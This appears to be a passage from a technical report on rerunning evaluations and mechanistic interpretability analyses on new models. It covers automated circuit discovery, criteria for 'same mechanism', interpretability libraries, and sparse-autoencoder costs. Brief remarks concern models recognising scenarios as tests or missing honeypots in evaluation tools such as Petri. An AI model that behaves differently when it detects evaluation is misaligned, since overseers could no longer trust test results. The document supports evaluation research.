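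Running an anchor also takes little work compared with the undetected errors it can prevent. Companies withdraw old models, so a package should use at least one anchor with open weights.

Controls can be simple. Kapoor and Narayanan's composite numbers were a negative control for the claim that GPT-4 could recognise primes. A useful positive control for a scoring program is to write some correct answers in the new model's usual format and check that the program accepts them. That would have exposed the problem with GPT-4's code in minutes. Kissane and colleagues ran a negative control on their own methods by having a judge rate the realism of genuine transcripts, and the judge confidently labelled some of them as tests. This is one reason they preferred paired comparisons to ratings.

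*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses two statistics to check individual test items. An item's difficulty is the average score that models get on it. Its discrimination is the correlation between models' scores on that item and their total scores on all the others. A discrimination near or below zero is a warning sign, because it means that stronger models do no better on the item than weaker ones. Truong and colleagues used related statistics to flag questions in nine benchmarks for expert review, and up to 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws.

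*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* offers some encouraging evidence for reruns. It reports that the difficulty and discrimination of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, tested on 122 models, stayed fairly stable when the mix of models changed. But many questions had become too easy for models released after June 2024, so a question with stable difficulty and discrimination can still be useless for testing newer models.

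More fundamentally, item statistics can miss a change that affects every question. To find a question that behaves differently in new models, researchers must first match old and new models on ability, which they usually estimate from the same test. If a new model has trained on every question, or recognises every scenario as a test, the whole effect is included in its estimated ability and no single question stands out. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) faces a similar problem when comparing versions of a benchmark in different languages, because the language itself affects how well models do overall. Matching is also impossible if every new model outscores every old one. These cases require a second, separately designed measure of the property.

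Reading transcripts takes the most human time, but it uncovered the missed honeypots in Petri and the unexecuted divisions in GPT-4's reasoning. Finding common faults need not take long. A problem that affects 5% of transcripts has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 60, which takes five hours to read at five minutes per transcript. If the reader finds that the new model ignored the prompt, never reached the honeypot or answered in a form the program could not read, the rerun should record "does not apply" until someone repairs the test.

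## Whether automated circuit discovery finds the same mechanism again

A behavioural test cannot show whether a new model uses the same mechanism as an earlier one, so researchers search each model for its circuit, the components and connections that produce its behaviour on one task. Programs can now do much of this search, so a package can repeat it on every new model with open weights, but deciding whether the new circuit matches the old one is harder.

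### A circuit found by hand

The best-known example comes from a task called indirect object identification. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out the mechanism for this in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

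The logit difference measures the behaviour. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities, and the difference is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Over 100,000 sentences, it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name.

To find the heads responsible, they used path patching, a form of activation patching. In activation patching, researchers replace an internal value with its value from another input and observe how the output changes. Path patching changes only what one head sends directly to a chosen destination. The replacement values came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice.

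The search ran backwards from the output:

1. Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct contribution to the output. A few heads in the late layers had a large effect. Three of them attend to "Mary" and copy it, so the researchers named them name mover heads.
2. They looked for whatever makes the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John", and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer them away from "John".
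3. They traced those four heads' information to earlier heads, including induction heads, which detect that "John" has already occurred.

From input to output, the algorithm detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the remaining name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The group names are the researchers' interpretation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5 could recite the published circuit, so an AI agent that supplies these names may only be repeating the literature.

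When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the logit difference was still 3.10, or 87% of the original. But disabling all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. In a stricter test, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared how much each got worse. A targeted search found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original logit difference. Even this carefully studied circuit is therefore incomplete, which matters because later researchers judged automated methods by how well they recovered it.

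### Four ways to automate the search

The automated methods do the patching, but people still choose the task and the prompts. The program treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (the part of each layer that processes every position separately). An edge joins two components if the later one reads the earlier one's output. Each prompt is paired with a corrupted version, such as the same sentence ending in "Mary gave a drink to", which reverses the answer. The program removes an edge by replacing the value sent along it with the value from the corrupted prompt.

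Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It tests one edge at a time:

1. Start with the whole graph and order the components from the output back to the input.
2. At the current component, temporarily remove one incoming edge.
3. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's. ACDC uses the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
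4. If the removal increased the divergence by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Do the same for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

If τ is 0.01 and the current divergence is 0.050, ACDC would delete an edge whose removal raises the divergence to 0.056 and keep one whose removal raises it to 0.080.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect which ones it keeps. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. Removing either one alone has little effect, so ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other, which is now essential. Conmy and colleagues noticed that the order affected the result in one of their own experiments.

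ACDC's most quoted result concerns the greater-than task. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which people had already found by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the published circuit. In 2023 this was good evidence that a program could do the tedious part of the work, but weaker evidence that the method was dependable. On indirect object identification, ACDC missed the attention heads that make the correct answer less likely unless the threshold for keeping an edge was very small. On two tiny models built from known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs, but recovered the exact circuit when it replaced them with zeros.

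ACDC is also slow, because it has to run the model at least once for every edge. CodeLlama-13B, a programming model, has 3.88 million edges.

Attribution patching avoids those runs by estimating each effect from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes as each internal number changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges:

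estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient.

Suppose the activation on an edge consists of two numbers, corruption changes them by (2, −1), and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1). The estimate is

2 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.1 = 0.5,

so the metric should rise by about 0.5 if the program corrupts that edge. Two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients, give the estimates for every edge at once. The program then keeps the edges with the largest estimates, ignoring their signs.

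The calculation assumes that the metric changes in a straight line, which it often doesn't. Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in exact effects in a small model. The method also fails with the KL divergence, whose gradient is zero when nothing has been removed. Even so, it matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

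However, matching a hand-found circuit is a doubtful test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) examined the smallest attribution-patching circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components for indirect object identification. The circuit had 0% faithfulness, meaning that on its own it reproduced none of the full model's behaviour on the task. A circuit can contain nearly all the right components and still lack an essential connection.

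Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. If the average gradient in the example were (0.15, 0.1), the estimate would drop from 0.5 to 0.2. Researchers commonly use five points, which takes about five times as much computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the metric curves.

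Edge pruning, from Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, considers all the edges together. Each edge gets a mask z between 0 and 1, and carries

z × clean activation + (1 − z) × corrupted activation.

Edge pruning keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a mask on each edge to preserve the model's output with as few edges as possible. At the end, it rounds each mask to 0 or 1. On a version of indirect object identification with many sentence templates, the resulting circuit was as faithful as the next-best method's, which had 2.65 times as many edges. On CodeLlama-13B, edge pruning found a circuit with 0.04% of the edges that matched the full model on a logic task.

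| Method | Cost | Gain | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | At least one run of the model per edge | Measures actual effects, given the deletions so far | Slow, and sensitive to order and threshold |
| Attribution patching | Two forward runs and one backward pass | Scores every edge at once | The straight-line estimate can be far off |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | About five times as much | More faithful circuits | Still scores each edge separately |
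| Edge pruning | A training run for the masks, with extra memory | Small circuits, with edges judged together | Needs several GPUs for large models |

### What the benchmark says about these methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared such methods on four tasks and four open language models. The corrupted inputs are the same for everyone, and a private test set for indirect object identification uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data. If m is the logit difference, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

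f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)].

If the full model scores 3.5, the empty circuit −0.5 and the circuit 2.7, then f is (2.7 + 0.5)/(3.5 + 0.5), or 0.8. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measure the area between the resulting curve and the line f = 1. A method therefore scores 0 if its circuits match the full model's score at every size. Random circuits in GPT-2 small score about 0.75 on indirect object identification.

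Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall, scoring 0.04 or lower for indirect object identification on all four models. Exact testing of every edge scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, possibly because the method is so slow that the researchers had to use fewer examples. The researchers tested the hardest set of science questions only on Llama-3.1 8B, where the best score was 0.18, compared with 0.01 for indirect object identification on the same model. In a later competition on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

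The best method on the benchmark is not always the best one for a package. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared ACDC with integrated gradients on a copying task. In Pythia-1.4B, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 2% for integrated-gradient circuits of the same size. The paper's task, models and measure all differed from the benchmark's. A circuit gets a good logit difference by favouring one answer over one alternative, but to be accurate here it had to rank the right token above every other token in the vocabulary.

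The choice of measure even affects whether a model counts as able to do the task. In Wang and colleagues' study, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its accuracy was 92% in the benchmark, where the model had to generate the answer, and 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The much more capable Llama-3.1 8B scored only 71% in the benchmark, perhaps because it often continues the sentence sensibly with something other than a name. A package that requires 80% accuracy before it searches for a circuit would return "does not apply" for Llama, although rewording the prompts might be enough for the model to pass.

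The benchmark also doesn't show whether automated circuit discovery finds the same mechanism again, because a method could get a perfect score on all four models and find a different mechanism in each.

### Same edges, same roles or same algorithm

"The same mechanism" could mean that two circuits have the same edges. Within one model, this overlap is easy to compute, usually as the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The measure has little meaning between separately trained models, because head 9 in layer 9 of one model has no special relationship to the head with the same number in another, which may not have a layer 9 at all.

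Finding the same mechanism again could also mean that both circuits contain components with the same roles, such as name movers, wherever those components are. Or it could mean that both circuits carry out the same algorithm, whichever components do each step.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They tracked circuits over 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that individual attention heads changed function. In Pythia-160M, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task.

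To see whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M and measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected types of attention head. These shares stayed fairly stable through training and were also high in the larger models. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output.

That is encouraging for reruns, but at a share of 55%, heads outside the description still produce almost half of a step's effect. The circuits also differed. Pythia-160M's had no heads that directly detect duplicate tokens, although the larger models' did. Heads that lower the probability of repeated words helped the Pythia models by suppressing the wrong name, while similar heads in GPT-2 small had worked against the right one. All the models came from one family and were trained on the same data,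 and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different edges imply a different computation. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the same five words again, after which the model had to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

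Even two searches on the same model with words from the same band often chose different edges. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard similarity between their edge sets was 0.385, at which two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 56. But the circuits worked about as well on each other's test data as on their own. Across the five models, accuracy on another search's data was between 99.0% and 101.7% of accuracy on a circuit's own data.

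Similarity between bands was slightly lower, at 0.366. To test whether this meant that the model handles rare and common words differently, the researchers started with the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges that only one band's circuits contained. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others, so the edges found in only one band's circuits were useful for every band.

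As a positive control, the team also trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. One result, from Pythia-1.4B, fits the conclusion less well. Circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their explanation is plausible, but a package that required a circuit to recover 80% of the model's accuracy would have recorded a failure.

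Edge overlap is also unreliable for comparing models of different sizes. For searches on the same band, it fell from 0.795 in Pythia-70M to 0.385 in Pythia-1.4B, although the circuits remained interchangeable. Larger models probably contain more equivalent routes that ACDC could find. Using overlap as the decision rule would therefore make the mechanism appear less stable in larger models, which is construct drift in a white-box test.

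### When a different circuit is a real difference

Copying may be an unusually uniform task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and tested each version's circuit on the other versions. A circuit failed to transfer if it was less faithful on another version than that version's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

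For repeated sequences, all nine pairs of versions transferred in both directions, which agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues' result. For indirect object identification, only 3 of 21 pairs transferred in both directions, while 14 transferred in one direction and 4 in neither. Across all tasks, 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions.

This rule is strict, and a one-way failure can mean only that one version needs everything the other does plus something more. Some shortfalls were large, though. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B read which object was in which box and then had to name the contents of one box. The circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

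Rai and colleagues also found that a faithful circuit can contain more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, so the two tasks use different mechanisms. But when the researchers ran a single search on a mix of both tasks' prompts, they found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of the circuits found for each task separately. A package that averages over varied prompts can therefore report one faithful circuit in every new model without showing that the circuit contains two mechanisms.

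Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, offers a way to look for such divisions. Sun split addition into 64 subtasks by how many digits each number has, from one to eight, and ranked the edges of Gemma-2-2B by their importance for each subtask. Sun treated two subtasks as using equivalent circuits if the rank correlation between their lists was above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.4 gave one family of circuits, 0.6 gave roughly five, and a cut-off close to 1 gave each subtask its own. The data don't determine how many mechanisms there are, so the package's author has to choose the cut-off.

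The differences between circuits coincided with differences in performance. The model used noticeably different circuits depending on whether the longer number came first or second, and swapping the numbers sometimes changed its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A single general method of addition would not depend on the order. This is a correlation within one model, and Sun did not test whether a circuit persists in the model's successor. But it suggests that some structural differences affect performance, unlike those in the copying task.

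Heads and edges in one model have no counterparts in a separately trained model, so comparing the two requires something else. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, ICML 2026) trained a common set of features for pairs of large vision models. A feature here is a pattern of internal activity that may represent, for example, a visual concept. The features that both models' circuits used, typically a few hundred per pair, gave 89% to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features in the common set appeared in only one model's circuit.

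The researchers also used the shared features to transfer a class of image from one model to the other without further training the second model. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the transfer would be hard to do if the features did not really correspond. However, the training is designed to find common features, and image classification may be a favourable case, so this result does not justify expecting 89% to 98% for a language model's reasoning.

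### How the verdict on a rerun depends on the rule

The table applies each meaning of "same" to three of the comparisons above.

| Meaning of "same" | Two searches on Pythia-1.4B, copying task | Pythia-160M before and after a name mover stops working | GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, indirect object task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same edges | Fails: similarity of 0.385 | Fails: different heads do the work | Does not apply: the heads have no counterparts |
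| Same roles | Holds: the core copying heads recur | Holds: other heads take over | Partly holds: one type of head is missing and another has the opposite effect |
| Same algorithm | Holds: the circuits are interchangeable | Holds, by the shares of effect at each step | Holds for the outline: suppress the repeated name, copy the other |

People usually care about the algorithm, but it is also the easiest criterion to satisfy by accident. If the package describes the algorithm only as "output the name that occurs once", every model that can do the task will pass. The description has to include intermediate steps that a model could do the task without. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small suppresses "John" mostly by tracking where the name first occurred, and less by tracking which name it was. A new model that relied mainly on the name itself would fit the general description but not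 this more specific one.

Several settings can change the verdict even after the researcher has chosen a definition. The box circuit scored 0.93 with one set of prompts and 0.27 with another. The ablation method, which determines what replaces the removed activity, matters as much. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used values from corrupted prompts, their circuits reached average accuracies of 88% to 96% in the four larger models, but accuracy in the largest models fell to near chance when they used zeros.

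Results can also depend on which edges a study keeps, a setting that is easy to overlook. Many studies keep *all* the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including those that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Changing this setting in a rerun could therefore turn a clear failure into a near-perfect pass.

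Moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed the size of the circuits by a factor of two to three, but it changed the usefulness of one band's edges for the other bands by at most 5.5 percentage points. A claim such as "the circuit uses 3% of the edges" therefore depends mostly on the threshold, while a claim that two circuits can stand in for each other depends on it less.

A written description may not be enough to reproduce the threshold rule. Bayat Makou and colleagues' formula compares τ with the total divergence, but Conmy and colleagues' algorithm compares it with the increase in divergence from removing one edge. The finished circuits have divergences more than a hundred times τ, so the program presumably uses the increase. Someone who implemented the printed formula would get very different circuits.

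A package for circuits should therefore store the search and its settings rather than a list of edges to look for. On each new model, it should first check that the model can do the task, then search several times and keep the edges that recur. In the copying study, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The package should also test each circuit on the other circuits' prompts, because two circuits' overlap and their faithfulness on the original prompts don't show whether they do the same thing.

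This is affordable for small models. The copying study's extractions took about 736 GPU-hours for five models, or roughly 1,500 dollars at an assumed two dollars an hour. That is well above the 200 dollars in the earlier cost model but less than its allowance for human checking. None of the language models in these studies had more than 13 billion parameters, and the cost for much larger ones could be far higher.

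Changing the prompt can then test the claimed algorithm. If a model finds the answer by suppressing whichever name occurs twice, repeating the *other* name should make it choose the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gave away the drink, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but it doesn't depend on any edge, threshold or ablation method. If a new model passes the circuit comparison but the extra sentence about Mary doesn't make it err more often, the package should not report that the algorithm is the same until someone has found out why.

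## Software that lets white-box analyses run on many model families

Searching for a circuit means reading and replacing values inside a model, so the code must specify where those values are. Most researchers load open models through a Hugging Face library whose code differs between model families. For example, the list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama (Dumas 2025, *nnterp*).

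### Where the code breaks

A wrong name does little harm because the program stops with an error. Many other differences let it finish and return a wrong number.

Model families implement attention heads differently. A head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position it can attend to, then collects the *values* from those positions. According to the *Architecture Adapter Specification* for TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, Llama has separate matrices for queries, keys and values, whereas GPT-2 combines them into one matrix that the program has to split. Many newer models also share keys and values between heads. Llama-3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys, so an experiment meant to replace one head's keys changes where four heads attend.

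Normalisation, which rescales activations to keep them in a stable range, can also distort a measurement. GPT-2 normalises the input to each attention block, and Gemma 2 normalises the output as well, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) show in *Gemma Scope*. A script that treats a head's raw output as the head's contribution to the prediction works on GPT-2 but gets the size of that contribution wrong on Gemma 2.

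Tokenisers, which cut text into tokens, may make "Mary" one token in one model and two in another, so a script that always reads the fourth token can get the wrong word. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) matches positions between models by extending each model's stretch of tokens until all the stretches spell the same text.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding error can make the router choose a different expert, and the error then grows. Replacing an activation can also make the router switch experts, so part of the measured effect may come from that switch.

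Some layers have no ordinary attention. Ognev and colleagues note that three of every four blocks in Qwen3.5-2B use linear attention, which keeps a running summary instead of a weight for every pair of positions. The induction test can therefore score only the heads in the remaining quarter. A high score there still supports the claim, but a low one is weak evidence against it because the other blocks may be performing induction.

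### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

In the first two major versions of TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created, the developers dealt with these differences by rewriting each architecture as one standard transformer. An analysis written once could then run on every supported model. But each new architecture took a lot of work to add, and any departure from the original code could be a bug.

NNsight lets researchers specify which values to read or replace while a model runs, without changing the model's code. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, separate these instructions from the machine that carries them out, so the same experiment can run on a laptop or on NDIF, a shared service for models too large for most users to host. The drawback of leaving the code unchanged is that each model keeps its own names for its components. Dumas's nnterp adds common names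 on top of NNsight, so that `layers_output[5]` means the same thing in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma.

TransformerLens has since switched to wrapping as well. Its maintainer, Jonah Larson (2026), explains in *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of the April 2026 release, that support for new models had lagged behind the field. Version 2.0 launched with about two dozen model families, and version 3.0 with 48 architectures. The old rewritten models still work but are due for removal in the next major version.

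| Design | Uniformity | Exactness | Work before a new architecture runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten models (TransformerLens 1 and 2) | High | Can differ from the original | Reimplement the architecture |
| Wrapped models (NNsight) | Low, since each model keeps its own names | Runs the original code | Usually little |
| Wrapped, with common names (nnterp) | Layers and blocks, but not single heads | Runs the original code | Write renaming rules, with extra work for attention weights |
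| Wrapped, with adapters (TransformerLens 3) | High for most transformers | Runs the original code | Write and test an adapter |

Wrapping shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. An adapter for Marian, a family of translation models, had to handle several small differences from a similar architecture, including a different scale for the token embeddings and an extra term in the final logits. New architectural components also keep appearing. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists explanations of a new kind of sparse attention and of "gated residuals" added in August. Larson is working on a tool that would have Claude draft the adapters.

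The change of design can alter the results of old packages. Earlier versions of TransformerLens simplified the weights by default, merging part of each normalisation step into the next matrix and centring some weights around zero. This preserves the model's predictions, apart from rounding, but changes some of its internal values. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, version 3 keeps the raw weights unless the user asks for the old processing. After an upgrade, a package that measures each head's direct contribution to a logit could therefore give a different answer on the same model without any error message. The induction score should stay the same, because the processing doesn't change where heads attend.

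*vLLM-Lens* describes a tool that speeds up the analysis of large models by building on faster software for running them. In the paper's test, which saved one layer's activations while a 30-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 replies, the tool was 8.1 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens.

### Replacing the output of one head

Take head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers in the indirect object circuit. At each position, the layer's 12 heads produce 64 numbers each. The model joins them into a row of 768 and multiplies the row by an output matrix, which mixes the heads together. If z₉ is head 9's output and W₉ is the part of the matrix that applies to it, the attention block's output is

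z₀W₀ + z₁W₁ + … + z₁₁W₁₁ + b,

where b is a constant. To change only head 9, the program has to replace z₉ before the multiplication.

In the rewritten design, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves the values at `blocks.9.attn.hook_z`, where the library stores each attention head's values separately. During a second run, on the original prompt, a short function overwrites head 9's 64 numbers at the last position with the saved ones. The same function works on any other model in the library once the layer and head number are changed.

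With NNsight, the researcher has to find the output matrix in GPT-2's own code, where it is called `transformer.h[9].attn.c_proj`, and read its input, a row of 768 numbers. Counting from zero, head 9 occupies numbers 576 to 639. The researcher saves that slice from the corrupted run and writes it into the same place in the original run. The result should be the same, but getting it depends on knowing the name of the matrix, the order of the heads and their width.

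In Llama-3.1 8B, the attention output matrix is `model.layers[9].self_attn.o_proj` and each head is 128 numbers wide. If someone updates the matrix name but leaves the head width at 64, the program will replace the second half of head 4 instead of head 9. It will run without an error, the prediction will probably change a little, and the package will report that head 9 has a small effect.

The common names in nnterp don't prevent this, because they give access to the attention block's input and output but not to single heads. In *MURANO*, Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) built a library on top of nnterp that lets users select a single head. They used it to replace head outputs in GPT-2 small and compared the effects with those in the original study of the circuit. They call this a reproduction, but it is a replication in the sense used here.

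The three main name movers again contributed most to the right answer, and the same two heads pushed most strongly against it. A finer test disrupted the signal from the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This lowered the logit difference through two of the name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the original and corrupted prompts, but raised it by 4.9% through the third. A package that required the same effect in all three would have returned "fails" on the model where researchers found the circuit.

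### Catching silent errors

An update to Hugging Face's library can break an analysis without raising an error. Layers in Llama and Qwen models used to return a tuple, a short list whose first item held the activations for every prompt in the batch. From version 4.54, they returned the activations directly. Code that took the first item still ran, but it now got the activations for only the first prompt. Dumas writes that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. nnterp, which tests every model as it loads, detected the change. Its tests check, among other things, that outputs have the expected shape, that attention weights add up to 1, and that an intervention changes the output.

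A second kind of check sends the same text through the tool and the original model, with no intervention, and finds the largest difference between their logits:

D = max |logit(tool) − logit(original)|.

For a wrapped model, D should be zero or close to it. Larson's release includes a suite of such comparisons for its adapters. The tolerance has to suit the architecture. For example, the TransformerLens page *Special Cases* reports that errors in the logits of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002 at reduced precision.

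The half-head mistake in Llama would pass all these tests, because the shapes are right, the intervention changes the output, and without an intervention the model is the original. A better test is to add up the heads' separate contributions and compare the total with the attention block's real output. Thirty-two slices of 64 numbers cover only 2,048 of Llama's 4,096, so the total would be visibly wrong. Murano has a similar safeguard, which reports how far the sum of the separate contributions to a logit is from the actual total.

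The standard test suite in TransformerLens is written for models with the parts of a transformer, so it skips Mamba. The developers wrote separate tests for Mamba instead. The library can also compute an attention-like matrix for Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. An induction package could use that matrix to return a score where it would otherwise return "does not apply". But the entries need not be positive or add to 1, so a threshold of 0.3 would have no clear meaning.

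Passing every check shows only that the program replaced the intended output. The head with the same number may do a different job in another model, so a portable package should look for heads by what they do. Makou and colleagues found that the three name movers put between 46% and 81% of their attention on the right name and, in a separate test, that they tend to copy the names they attend to. Heads in a new model that met similar criteria would be candidates, and the package could then replace their outputs to see whether the answer depends on them.

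### Dictionaries that fit one model

Some analyses use features, not heads. A sparse autoencoder is a learned dictionary that splits an activation into a few active features from a list of thousands or millions. Given an activation x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ sets most entries of f to zero and training makes x̂ close to x. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts the output of an MLP block from the block's input. Both learn directions among one model's internal numbers, and those numbers have different meanings in another model, so no adapter can simply load the old dictionary.

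Training new dictionaries can cost far more than the rest of a rerun. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 2,000 of them, covering every layer of Gemma 2's 2B and 9B models and a few layers of the 27B. They stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. At an assumed two dollars per GPU-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per GPU, that compute would cost roughly 87,000 dollars, excluding storage. The budget for making an entire package in the earlier cost model was 15,000 dollars.

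Few packages need a whole collection of dictionaries. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that the usual three dictionaries per layer would mean 240 for an 80-layer model. It uses only four, about ten layers apart, and one of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. With so few dictionaries, the method shows which information the model needs but not where the model computes it.

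Public collections of dictionaries cover only existing models, so each new model needs new dictionaries. Google DeepMind trained a new collection, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides two dictionaries for each of the 272 layers in seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. When Qwen3.8-27B followed, a user trained 64 more dictionaries for *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, using 110 million tokens of code for each. Gemma Scope's dictionaries had used at least 4 billion tokens each, so the two collections are hardly comparable. A new dictionary also has new feature numbers and needs new labels. A package therefore has to find each feature again by what activates it, rather than by a number such as 1466.

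Ognev and colleagues tried to avoid this repetition by training one dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters each. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. They then froze it and added more models by training only the parts that translate each new model's activations. Even Qwen3.5-2B, which uses linear attention, reached 97% of the result from its own dictionary.

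Scores for how clearly a label described a feature had a correlation of 0.93 between models, while scores for the feature's effect on the output had a correlation of only 0.48. A package could reasonably use a shared dictionary to find which features represent a topic in a new model, but it would still have to intervene on those features to learn how the model uses them.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a shared space for activations and used it to train probes, simple classifiers that detect properties such as refusal or toxicity. Probes trained on four models worked almost as well on a fifth, averaging 0.959 compared with 0.966 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe for bias dropped to 0.853, from at least 0.956 on the original four. The researchers had first tested how well each candidate model's activations could be matched to a reference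 model's activations for the same text. Every candidate scored either at least 90% or at most 5%, and they kept only the high scorers. A package could run the same screen and record "does not apply" for models that fail it.

### Closed weights

All of this software needs access to a model's weights, so outsiders can run white-box packages only on open-weight models. With NDIF, researchers don't need to own the hardware, but they still need a model with open weights. Even a long series of white-box reruns may therefore provide little evidence about closed models, which could differ in size, architecture or training.

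A closed model's developer can still run the package privately. Nanda, frustrated with the public tools after leaving Anthropic, wrote TransformerLens and modelled much of it on Garcon, the company's internal tool. But outsiders can't inspect the developer's adapter, where mistakes like the half-head slice occur. If the developer also published the results of the checks, including the comparison with the original model and the sum over heads, readers would at least know that the program had measured the right part of the model.

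## Whether scripted training sweeps recover the same scaling law

A training sweep doesn't need anyone else's weights, because the package trains its own models. The package stores a grid of model sizes and data amounts, a training recipe, a procedure for fitting a formula (the scaling law) to the results, and usually a prediction about a model larger than any in the grid. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) divides the work into designing the recipe, training, evaluating and fitting. In the best-known case, researchers made mistakes in both the recipe and the fit, and others took until 2024 to find them.

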